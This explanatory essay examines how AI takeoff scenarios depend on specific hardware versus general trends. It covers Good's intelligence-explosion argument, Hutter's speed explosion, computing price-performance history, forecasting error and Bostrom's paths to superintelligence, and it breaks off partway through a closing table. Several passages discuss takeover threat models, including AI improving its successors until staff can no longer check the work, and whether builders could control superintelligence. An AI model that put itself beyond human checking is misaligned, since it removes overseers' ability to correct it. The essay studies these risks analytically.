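# Specific technologies and general trends in AI takeoff scenarios

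## What a takeoff scenario assumes about technology

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from being roughly as useful as a human in research to far exceeding human ability. A takeoff scenario describes how that period could unfold, including what the AI systems do, who runs them, and what happens to everyone else. Mathematicians, economists and AI researchers have been writing such scenarios since the late 1950s, and each has had to decide how much to say about the technology.

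A scenario that names specific machines is easy to picture, and readers can check it. If it depends on a certain chip existing by a certain year, they can see whether the chip exists by then. But engineers replace machines, and when they do, the whole scenario can seem refuted even if only its date was wrong. A scenario that names no machines avoids this problem but may say so little that no observation could count against it. It helps to ask what each of a scenario's conclusions requires of the hardware, and doing that takes some vocabulary.

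### The terms

The classic measure of a takeoff is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do) to superintelligence. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* traces this measure to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Because AGI and superintelligence are both vague endpoints, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses a more definite measure, the time from when AI could easily do a fifth of all cognitive tasks in place of people to when it could do all of them.

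An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, accelerating AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the usual version, in which AI designs better software for AI, which produces more capable AI, which then designs even better software. This kind of cycle is called a *feedback loop*. A takeoff can happen without an intelligence explosion, since people could in principle make all the improvements themselves at a steady pace.

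A *scenario* describes a sequence of events, such as a laboratory automating its research and a rival stealing the system. A *forecast* gives probabilities, such as a 20% chance of automated research by 2030. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true in full, so it is a mistake to read a scenario as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, produces both, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) mentions the group's next big scenario and its estimates of timelines and takeoff speeds as separate pieces of work.

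A scenario's *route* is the particular technology, or sequence of technologies, by which it reaches its outcome. One route is training ever larger neural networks on specialised chips. Another is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain does. A *general trend* is a measured rate of change that leaves the technology unnamed. For example, *AI scaling*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, a figure that does not specify a chip or manufacturer.

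*Compute* means the number of calculations used to train or run an AI system, or the hardware capacity to perform them. *Transformative AI and Compute* applies the term to digital, analog, mechanical and quantum computers and to the brain, but analyzes only digital machines. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, measured against a fixed starting year, a definition close to that in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If a laboratory has ten times the hardware it had in 2024, and its new training methods reach the same result with a fifth of the calculations, its effective compute is fifty times the 2024 level. An author can give this total without specifying how much of the gain came from chips and how much from software.

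Last, a *load-bearing assumption* is one whose removal changes the conclusion. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives an example. When legislators drafted the European Union's AI Act, pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data) took 90–99% of all training compute, and pre-training compute was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Developers now get much of their improvement from other stages, so it has become a worse guide. A rule that identifies capable models by their pre-training compute depends entirely on the assumption that this compute indicates capability, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about the brand of chip.

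### Good's argument

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion is more than sixty years old and fits in a paragraph. The mathematician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
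3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good deliberately left hardware components out of these steps. He said his paper would make "no reference to transistors, diodes, and cryogenics", though he added in brackets that cryogenics would save power.

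Elsewhere in the paper, Good guessed that the first such machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters and receivers linking the artificial neurons. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Large neural networks were eventually built, but without the radio links, and the century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. The five steps don't depend on any of these guesses. Good didn't guess what later machines would be like, because other machines would design them.

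The argument has a gap, because a machine that can design a better machine might not set off an explosion. It might improve itself slightly, find the next improvement harder, and stall. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, lists three conditions for better software to drive an explosion. Further improvements must not become steeply harder, intelligence must have no ceiling just above the human level, and progress must be limited mainly by intelligence rather than by physical processes that nobody can speed up. The last condition makes hardware relevant again, since a machine that has to wait for a factory before each improvement is limited by a physical process.

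Good's replies to objections also rely on hardware. One objection was that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and he answered that it could gradually improve itself by "acquiring new equipment". B. V. Bowden had objected on British television in 1962 that nobody need build a machine with a man's intelligence when the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if a human-level machine were possible, one at double the cost would fairly probably be ultraintelligent. He had no measurements to support this claim about how ability grows with equipment. His case therefore doesn't depend on a particular kind of hardware, but it does assume that more or better hardware keeps making machines more able.

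The argument also gives no date or rate for the explosion, and it does not settle who would control the result. Good's guess of the twentieth century was separate, and steps 1 to 5 would read the same whether the explosion took an afternoon or a hundred years. Good put the value of the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that this value could be positive or negative. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Later writers sometimes leave out this uncertainty. Forethought, for example, quotes the 1965 passage but stops just before the proviso about docility.

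### Date, speed and kind of outcome

The date of a takeoff is the year it begins, and its speed is how long it takes from there. The kind of outcome is who holds power afterwards and whether people can still correct what the machines do. A scenario usually covers all three, and each can depend on technology in a different way.

Date and speed are easy to confuse. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* describes how its author long took "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time, when the people using the phrase often meant a smooth one. Speed and an intelligence explosion are also separate assumptions. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the published views of the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree on whether one project will pull away from the rest. The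 economist Robin Hanson expects no explosion, but he does expect an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

A hypothetical example shows how a change of hardware affects each. A laboratory needs a hundred times its present effective compute before its AI can take over its research. Its algorithms don't improve until then, and its hardware capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, the rate in Epoch's figure. With today's accelerators, the specialised chips on which firms train and run AI, the laboratory reaches that level in about 4.8 years. The AI then improves its successors, which improve theirs, and before long the staff can no longer check the work.

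The same scenario could include an unknown chip that goes on sale after two years and gives ten times the capacity for the same money, with growth then continuing as before. The laboratory would reach its hundredfold increase after about 2.4 years, half the original time. The chip changes the date but not the kind of outcome, because everything after that point can stay as written, including the staff's inability to check the work.

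Whether a specific technology changes the speed of takeoff depends on what the AI spends its time waiting for. A faster chip shortens the takeoff if the wait is mostly for training runs to finish, but it may hardly help if the wait is for new factories.

The kind of outcome stays the same only because the unknown chip does the same job as the old one, in that it runs the same sort of AI and only the same few firms can afford it in bulk. If any small workshop could make the chip, the laboratory might have no lead to exploit. Forethought similarly argues that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would favour whoever already owns the chips and the best algorithms, while one that also needed new chip factories would spread power over many more companies and countries. The speed of takeoff can also change the kind of outcome. Planned Obsolescence points out that if a six-month lead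 in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country in front could probably impose its will on the others. In a slower takeoff, the same six months would give a much smaller advantage. An author who claims that an outcome holds on any hardware therefore has to say what the hardware must still do.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* goes further than the made-up story. In its model, whether an explosion eventually happens does not depend directly on which type of advanced AI people build first, because if that type cannot explode and another can, someone will build the other later. This assumes that people keep building, and it does not predict when the explosion would happen. The type still affects how sudden the change is. Someone 99% of the way to a whole brain emulation presumably has far less than 99% of its abilities, so that route could end in a jump, while building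 steadily larger neural networks might not.

### More intelligence, or the same intelligence run faster

So far, "far beyond human ability" has meant two different things, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He defines a *speed explosion* as a rapid increase in computational resources and an *intelligence explosion* as a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level, whatever its cause. His concrete example is a society of software minds in a simulated world, but he expects many of his points to hold whichever route people take.

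For the speed explosion he quotes an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years that researchers work on it, and suppose AI systems as fast as people take over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

an endless run of doublings in a finite time. Hutter expects the laws of physics to cut the series short, though only at speeds vastly beyond present computers. The sum asks a great deal of hardware all the same. Every term in it is a new generation of physical machines, and the building of those machines has to speed up in step with the thinking. And no term in it makes any of the researchers cleverer.

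Hutter considers whether speed makes an agent more intelligent by varying the pace of the agent and its environment. If both speed up by the same factor, nothing changes from the inside. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between events and should make better decisions. But it also gets less new information per thought, and there may be a limit to how much it can learn by thinking about limited information. If the extra computing power is used to run more agents of the same ability, no individual becomes more intelligent, and it is unclear whether the group does.

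Some problems also leave no room for improvement. Tic-tac-toe has a best strategy, and a machine a million times faster cannot beat it. Chess has a best strategy too (search every line to the end), but the search is far too large to carry out, so programs can keep getting closer to it. Hutter uses chess to show that an "explosion" can be an artefact of the scale. If a program's intelligence *I* rises steadily towards a perfect score of 1, nothing dramatic happens on that scale, but the same program's score measured by 1/(1 − *I*) goes to infinity as *I* nears 1. He thinks it plausible that intelligence can go well beyond the human level, since humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, and he knows of no good argument that humans are near the top. But he says it is unclear whether reaching those higher levels would count as an explosion.

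By definition, more computing power is enough for a speed explosion. An intelligence explosion needs a method that turns computing power into better decisions, and problems on which better decisions are possible. Which explosion a scenario requires depends on its conclusion. Speed is enough if the conclusion is that people can no longer follow what the machines are doing. Hutter argues that a simulated society running fast enough would become incomprehensible to anyone watching from outside, even if it began with ordinary human minds. A scenario in which machines find things no human could find in any length of time requires an intelligence explosion.

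Hutter finds it implausible that intelligence could explode without new hardware, even with better algorithms. Forethought gives about even odds that AI-driven improvements in software alone would sustain accelerating progress. Forethought's estimate has wide margins but deserves more weight, because it draws on data about how much a given amount of research has improved efficiency, while Hutter offers a judgement without a calculation. But the two claims are about different things. Forethought measures progress in effective compute, which rises whenever a program reaches the same result with fewer calculations. Hutter doubts that a program is more intelligent than another if it does exactly the same thing faster. On his account, a tenfold gain in efficiency is still a gain in speed until someone uses the saved calculations for a system that can do something new. Forethought says its figures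 translate into capability if the recent relationship between effective compute and capability continues to hold, so its conclusions about capability depend on that general trend rather than on a particular chip.

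## The price of computing across successive machine technologies

Writers on AI often treat *price-performance*, the computing capacity that a dollar buys, as a trend independent of the type of hardware. It has risen since the nineteenth century, while machines changed from metal wheels to silicon chips. If it keeps rising at a known rate regardless of the technology, scenario writers can project how much computing a laboratory will have in ten years without specifying which machines it will buy.

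### From clerks to microprocessors

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known version of the argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 bought on 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. They fall into five groups: electromechanical calculators, relay machines (which compute with electrically operated switches), and computers built from vacuum tubes, separate transistors, or integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. By his count, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

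The economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He measures speed relative to a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. At that speed, a million standard computations take 278 hours. The table gives his median for each period.

| Period | Main machines | Speed (clerk = 1) | Cost of a million computations (2006 dollars) |
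|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Pencil and paper | 1 | 458 |
| Late 19th century | Mechanical | 6.5 | 146 |
| 1900–39 | Mechanical, electromechanical | 18 | 92 |
| 1940–49 | Relays, first vacuum tubes | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1950–59 | Vacuum tubes | 118,000 | 0.76 |
| 1960–69 | Transistors | 2.9 million | 0.034 |
| 1970–79 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 75 million | 0.0006 |
| 1980–89 | Microprocessors | 150 million | 0.00005 |
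| 1990–99 | Microprocessors | 40 billion | 0.00000002 |
| 2000–06 | Microprocessors | 840 billion | 0.0000000001 |

(Nordhaus's paper prints $76.40 for the 1950s, evidently a slip, since his own growth rates imply $0.76.)

Between 1850 and 2006 the price fell by a factor of about seven trillion. But Nordhaus and Kurzweil disagree about the early decades. Kurzweil has a doubling every three years from 1910, while Nordhaus's regression has the price falling by 0.6% a year before 1945, a rate he cannot distinguish from zero. The trend then breaks sharply, around 1944, and computing improves by about 45% a year for the next six decades. (Nordhaus uses logarithmic rates, so 45% means multiplying by e^0.45, or about 1.57, each year.)

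On Nordhaus's figures, the step from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1930s gained perhaps a factor of ten. Fast growth began with relays and vacuum tubes, and it has continued through only two major replacements, by transistors and then by microprocessors. In the three decades before 2006, computing relied on a single design, the stored-program computer on a microprocessor descended from Intel's 4004 of 1971. More than half of the fall in price since the 1940s, measured in factors of ten, came after the 1970s, when the basic technology was not being replaced. The record is therefore strong evidence that engineers can improve one technology for a very long time, but weaker evidence for the claim that a successor always arrives when they can't.

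### Joining the series together

No single test covers both an abacus and a modern computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed a common measure in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, treating computing power as the information a machine delivers per second:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The formula's denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator increases with the length of the numbers a machine can handle and with the size of its memory, though doubling the memory adds only 1. The formula uses only facts that are on record for nearly every computer since 1940 and that historians can estimate for older devices. It does not account for software.

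Nordhaus linked several performance tests into one index, using addition time for the earliest machines, instructions per second for the middle decades, and suites of real programs for recent machines. Small errors at each link could have compounded over a trillionfold range, so he had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer. By Moravec's formula, these results made the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk, compared with 410 billion on the linked index. The two figures agree closely, at least for arithmetic. The early data are still weak. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered his price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12.

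Estimates of the growth rate of computing per dollar are also more reliable than estimates of its level. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* says that a graph in Nordhaus's earlier 2001 paper differs from other series, including Moravec's, by about seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), apparently because of a mislabelled axis. This discrepancy would not affect a scenario that uses only the growth rate, but it would shift one that dates AI by when $1,000 will buy a fixed number of calculations. AI Impacts gives a pace of one order of magnitude every four years for the 1980s and 1990s, and at that pace the date would be off by about 28 years.

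### Why a trend might outlast its machines

Kurzweil explains the trend as a chain of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then speeds up and levels off, and another takes over as it does. Together, the curves look like unbroken exponential growth. There are some ordinary economic reasons to expect this. A speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024) observes that customers buy computation and storage, and only chipmakers care about transistors. That demand doesn't depend on any one device, so a firm with a cheaper way to compute already has potential buyers. Several designs usually compete to meet the demand, and the industry needs only one to work.

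Kurzweil adds a feedback loop. In his simplest model, computing power is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power they have, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. The model doesn't depend on any particular device, but it assumes that each addition to knowledge produces the same increase in speed. If later improvements get harder to find, exponential growth doesn't follow.

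Other researchers have looked for the same pattern outside computing. One method groups machines by the job they do, so that a replacement stays in the same series as the device it replaced. Koh and Magee's *A functional approach for studying technological progress* extends this method to energy technology. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites Koh and Magee among several researchers who found roughly exponential improvement in many products, mostly much slower than in computing.

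One objection is that such a series includes only successful machines. Kurzweil chose 49 famous machines, and a design that failed to beat its rivals rarely becomes famous. Someone in 1950 would have had to guess which candidate technology would come next. In 2001, Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps in carbon nanotubes. Instead, the number of transistors per chip kept rising past 2019, and the leading AI chips are still silicon.

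Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing would get vastly cheaper, but he was too optimistic about how fast. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that time, has a listed peak of about 4 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so reaching his figure would take five. If an H100 costs $25,000, the five cost $125,000, which is about 125 times his forecast, or seven doublings. That is a delay of about seven years at his rate of one doubling a year, or fourteen at one every two years.

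Some technologies show no such trend. Coal, adjusted for inflation, costs about what it did in 1890, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has generally risen. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because they could not establish that those were improving. Their forecasting method therefore describes how technologies behave once they have a record of getting cheaper, and it can't be used to predict whether a new technology will get cheaper.

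### Faster processors and more processors

One part of the computing trend did stop. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues explained why smaller transistors could also run faster without overheating. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k, C and V both fall by k and f can rise by k. Power per transistor then falls by k², and so does its area, which means a square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat as before.

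This *Dennard scaling* broke down in the mid-2000s, because at lower voltages transistors leaked too much current when switched off. If transistors shrink by a factor of k in each dimension and f rises by the same factor while V stays fixed, each transistor uses as much power as before, but k² times as many fit in the same area. Halving a transistor's area would then double the heat per square millimetre.

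*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) summarises how processors have changed. Clock frequencies rose from a few megahertz to 3–4 gigahertz by the early 2000s and have barely changed since. The speed of a single thread (one sequence of instructions) rose nearly a thousandfold between the late 1980s and 2010, then levelled off. Transistor counts grew from over 100 million in the mid-2000s to over 10 billion in 2020. Designers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, and computation per dollar kept growing because those processors worked in parallel.

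That growth supports scenarios that need many AI workers more reliably than scenarios that need one AI to think ever faster, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. If a tenth of a job must run in sequence, a hundred processors finish it only about nine times as fast as one. Neural networks suit parallel hardware unusually well, since they consist mostly of multiplications that can happen at once. But a language model still produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the last.

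Yudkowsky's sum of ever-shorter doublings only works if each AI researcher thinks faster. But since the mid-2000s, cheaper computing has mainly made it possible to run more of them at once. A new technology could bring back rapid growth in serial speed, but the scenario would then depend on that technology rather than on the general trend.

### How far ahead the trend can see

Suppose a scenario's author is content with cheaper parallel computing and wants to know its price in ten years. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph gives an answer, but no indication of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond supply one. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*:

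y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year leaves the cost permanently above the old trend line, and the next year's progress starts from that higher cost. The more usual model assumes that costs scatter around a fixed trend line and return to it, which makes long-range forecasts look more reliable than they are.

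A forecaster who estimates μ from the last m years and looks t years ahead makes two kinds of error. Future shocks add t to the variance, in units of K². The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, and that mistake repeats every year, which adds t²/m. The total is

variance of the error = K² × (t + t²/m).

With 20 years of data and a ten-year horizon, that is 10 + 100/20 = 15. The typical error is the square root of this, about 3.9, times one year's noise. Correcting for having to estimate K from the same 20 years raises the multiple to 4.1. The second term, which comes from uncertainty about the trend itself, equals the first at a horizon of 20 years and exceeds it beyond that.

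For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimate μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24. The ten-year forecast is a fall of 5.0 in the logarithm of cost, which makes transistors about 150 times cheaper. The typical error is 3.9 × 0.24 = 0.93, or a factor of 2.5 either way, so a range of roughly 60 to 375 times cheaper would be unsurprising. Scenario writers will often find this error more useful when it is expressed in time. At a drift of 0.50 a year, 0.93 is a little under two years. An event that needs transistors 150 times cheaper could easily happen two years early or late, and the rest of the scenario should remain plausible in either case.

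Farmer and Lafond tested the method by using data from before various past dates to forecast later costs that were already known. Using only five years of data for each forecast let them make more than 8,000 forecasts across 53 technologies. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the model predicted, once they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. This carry-over widens the forecast range. With their estimate for transistors, the spread in the example rises from 3.9 to about 4.5 times the yearly noise. The historical data include some sudden changes of trend, so the test partly covers those. But no one has tested the method in conditions such as AI taking over chip design or a war closing the main factories.

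An alternative is Wright's law, which ties cost to the total number of units ever produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares it with extrapolating the trend over time and finds that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better, and that both methods usually miss in the same direction by a similar amount. This is expected when production grows steadily, because time and total output then rise together, but they might not in a takeoff. If AI firms suddenly ordered ten times as many chips, Wright's law would predict that prices would fall faster, while the trend over time would predict the same rate of decline as before.

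### Chip density, price-performance and training compute

Authors sometimes use "Moore's law" for three quantities that grow at different rates. The first is *chip density*, the number of transistors in a given area, which Intel co-founder Gordon Moore wrote about in 1965. The transistor counts that Katti and colleagues report imply growth of about 36% a year between the mid-2000s and 2020, but these counts are per processor, so some of the growth may come from larger chips. Katti and colleagues also cite a projection of a trillion transistors by the early 2030s, which would mean slightly faster growth.

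Price-performance can rise faster than transistor density because engineers also improve how a computer uses its transistors. Between 1982 and 2001, Nordhaus found, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implied. In his last period, which ends in 2006, a dollar bought about 1.8 times as much computation each year as the year before. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which includes cloud computing and new types of chip, finds that the cost of computation has continued to fall rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

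The third quantity, the compute used in the largest AI training runs, grows much faster than the other two. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that it has grown by a factor of around 4.5 a year since 2010, not counting better algorithms. They warn that many of the recent figures are informal estimates, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for 2022–2024. Epoch AI reports that compute capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, which is faster than price-performance but slower than training compute.

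Cheaper chips cannot account for most of a 4.5-fold annual rise. In Nordhaus's fastest decade, 1985–95, a dollar bought about 2.1 times as much computing each year as the year before. Even at that rate, hardware would account for only half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of about 2.1 (4.5 ÷ 2.1) to explain. If price-performance doubles every two years (a factor of 1.41 a year), hardware accounts for 23%. The other 77% must come mostly from larger budgets, with some help from longer training runs and chips that stand idle less often.

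That remaining factor is about 3.2 a year. If it came entirely from higher spending, the successor to a training run that costs $100 million today would cost over $30 billion in five years. Growth in training compute therefore depends largely on how much investors will spend. A new chip could replace the old one without disrupting that growth, but a loss of investor confidence could end it even if the price of computing kept falling. At the low end of the confidence interval, 1.5 times a year, better chips alone could explain nearly all the recent growth.

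### What could replace today's chips

If progress in conventional silicon stalls, Kurzweil's argument requires a successor technology. Joneckis, Koester and Alspector (2014) looked for one on behalf of US intelligence agencies in *An Initial Look at Alternative Computing Technologies for the Intelligence Community*. They expected CMOS, the standard way of making silicon chips, to reach the practical limit of miniaturization around 2024, and found no single technology that could replace it in all its uses. They also expected CMOS to remain dominant after 2024, and it has.

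Three candidates are now developed enough to compare with an AI accelerator. *Neuromorphic* chips imitate neurons, which exchange brief electrical spikes and use little power between spikes. *In-memory* chips do arithmetic where they store the numbers, which saves the energy needed to move data back and forth. *Photonic* chips compute with light.

Katti and colleagues list the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations a second and 5.65 trillion per watt. Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic chip, performs 15 trillion per watt, nearly three times the efficiency, but only 34 trillion in total. Matching one H100 would take more than a hundred Loihi 2 chips and over four times as much silicon, which is discouraging for price-performance. HERMES, an in-memory research chip from IBM, reaches 9.8 trillion operations per watt at low precision but only 2.5 trillion at high precision, less than half the H100's efficiency.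 These chips perform different kinds of operation, so the ratios are only rough.

Software holds neuromorphic chips back at least as much. Networks that communicate in spikes are hard to train, and most neuromorphic chips run models already trained on conventional hardware. Katti and colleagues expect the early uses to be in robots and sensors, and think data centres are unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips beside Nvidia's in the near term.

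Photonic chips are closer to mainstream AI, because they are very efficient at multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. GESDA's *Unconventional Computing*, a survey by a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, reports that two start-ups have unveiled processors combining light and electronics, and suggests that photonic hardware could become mainstream for AI within five years. It also describes a size limit that will be hard to overcome. Photonic components probably can't shrink as far as silicon ones, because they use wavelengths measured in micrometres, while the features on silicon chips are measured in nanometres.

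Electricity limits all of these designs, though some would use it more efficiently. Suppose a power shortage fixed the size of every data centre, and a new chip could train large models with Loihi 2's efficiency advantage. Firms could then do about 2.7 times as much computing with the same power. At 4.5-fold growth a year, they would use up that gain in about eight months.

Conventional chips may have little room left to become more efficient. Katti and colleagues cite a minimum for CMOS of around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, and the H100's figures imply about 177. The minimum can't be exact, since Loihi 2, also a CMOS chip, uses about 67, presumably because its operations are simpler.

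Memory is another limit that a faster processor may not remove. Katti and colleagues report that the largest language models have grown 240-fold every two years, while the memory on each chip has only doubled. They estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, has over a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Storing these takes several terabytes of memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding the model takes dozens of H100s. A photonic processor would still have to fetch the same parameters from memory. In-memory chips could ease the problem, but the best-developed ones rely on materials whose electrical properties vary from cell to cell and drift over time.

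Electricity is a *shared precondition*, meaning that several computing technologies all need it, and conventional memory is another for many designs. A scenario with three rival chips therefore doesn't have three independent chances of cheap computing, because a power shortage would hold back all three.

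## Bostrom's several paths to superintelligence

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes five paths to superintelligence, which he defines as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. These paths differ far more than rival chips, which are alternatives within one way of building intelligent machines, because some of the paths start from human brains instead. Bostrom argues that because there are several paths, people can be more confident that one of them will eventually lead to superintelligence.

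### The five paths

On the artificial intelligence path, programmers write software that can learn, form concepts and handle uncertainty. Evolution produced human intelligence, so programmers might in principle repeat the process in a simulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of a 2014 online guide to Bostrom's book, reports his rough conclusion that this would cost too much for at least a century. According to a participant in the group, Bostrom estimated that the simulation would take a year on a machine doing 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations a second, while $500 billion would then have bought a machine doing about 10²⁰. The participant thought that the methods used to train neural networks might search enough more efficiently than evolution to narrow the gap by ten orders of magnitude. Bostrom also considers a *seed AI*, a modest program that keeps improving its own design.

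Whole brain emulation requires microscopes that can scan a brain in enough detail, software that turns the scans into a working model, and computers that can run it. Bostrom thought steady progress could supply all three by very roughly the middle of the century. The physicist Richard Jones disagrees, arguing that an emulation would have to simulate individual molecules, which he considers infeasible. Bostrom also points out that the order in which the technologies arrive affects how much warning people get. If fast computers come last, researchers can presumably run slow or partial emulations for years beforehand. If the modelling software comes last, fast enough computers will already exist, and emulations could appear suddenly.

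*SRG 4*, the next part of the guide, covers the other three paths. Biological enhancement starts with modest gains from better nutrition. Genetic methods might go much further, particularly *iterated embryo selection*, which fits many rounds of selection into one human generation. Bostrom thinks these methods could produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

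Bostrom is much less hopeful about brain-computer interfaces. Implants carry serious health risks, and they have to compete with eyes and ears, which already bring information into the brain very well. Sending thoughts directly from one brain to another also looks infeasible, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

The last path is through networks and organisations. Groups of people become more capable when they communicate better, reward useful work and pool what their members know. Bostrom considers the whole internet a candidate for a superintelligent network.

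Experts disagreed about which approaches were promising. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% chose whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

### Why the path may still matter

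Bostrom expects most of the paths to end in machine superintelligence. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, he argues that enhancing human intelligence would speed up progress in computer science, so machines would overtake us sooner. He also thinks that attempts to emulate a brain would probably lead to *neuromorphic AI*, which uses some of the brain's principles without copying a particular brain, before they produced even a crude emulation.

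Bostrom thinks the choice of path might matter a lot, even if every path leads to machines with similar abilities. He compares several ways of building AI by how well the builders would understand the result. Working from mathematical first principles would force programmers to know what they were doing. Neuromorphic AI and brute-force search could both succeed with less understanding, so Bostrom likes them less. He most favors enhancing people first, so that more competent people oversee the transition to machine intelligence, even if this makes the transition happen sooner.

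Claims about whether people will be able to control superintelligence therefore depend more on the specific technology than does Bostrom's claim that it will arrive. If neuromorphic researchers succeed before the mathematicians do, superintelligence still arrives, but its builders may not know how it will behave.

### The arithmetic of several paths

Suppose each of the five paths has a 30% chance of success. Adding these chances gives 150%, which is impossible, because the sum counts a future in which two paths succeed twice. The correct method is to find the chance that all five fail and subtract it from 1. If the paths are independent, meaning that the success or failure of one doesn't change the chances of another, the result is

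1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, or 83%.

Now suppose that all five paths need the same thing, which has a 40% chance of being available. If it is, each path independently works 75% of the time; if not, they all fail. Each path still has a 30% chance of success (0.4 × 0.75), but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

0.4 × (1 − 0.25⁵) = 0.40, or 40%.

The total probability cannot exceed the probability of the shared precondition, however many paths an author adds. The table compares the two cases.

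| | Independent paths | Paths with a shared precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given path succeeds | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that at least one of five succeeds | 83% | 40% |
| Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | 97% | 40% |
| Chance of each other path once one has failed | 30% | 11% |
| Chance of each other path once one has succeeded | 30% | 75% |

The last two rows suggest that an author can check for dependence by imagining that one path has definitely failed and asking whether the others now look less likely. If emulation failed because nobody could scan a brain, embryo selection would look as promising as before, but if it failed because computers had stopped getting cheaper, AI would look less promising too.

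Bostrom's claim is about eventual success, so 30% may be too low for a path that has centuries to succeed. But even if every path were certain to work once the precondition was met, the total in the second case would still be 40%. More time could raise the total above 40% only by making the precondition more likely.

### What Bostrom's paths share

The next table gives a rough judgement of what each path requires.

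| Path | Neuroscience | Computing power | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Useful, perhaps unnecessary | A great deal | Good algorithms, large budgets |
| Whole brain emulation | Essential | A great deal | Fast, detailed brain scanning |
| Biological enhancement | Little, if genetic statistics are enough | Moderate | Very large genetic samples, public acceptance, time for children to grow up |
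| Brain-computer interfaces | Essential | Moderate | Safe implants |
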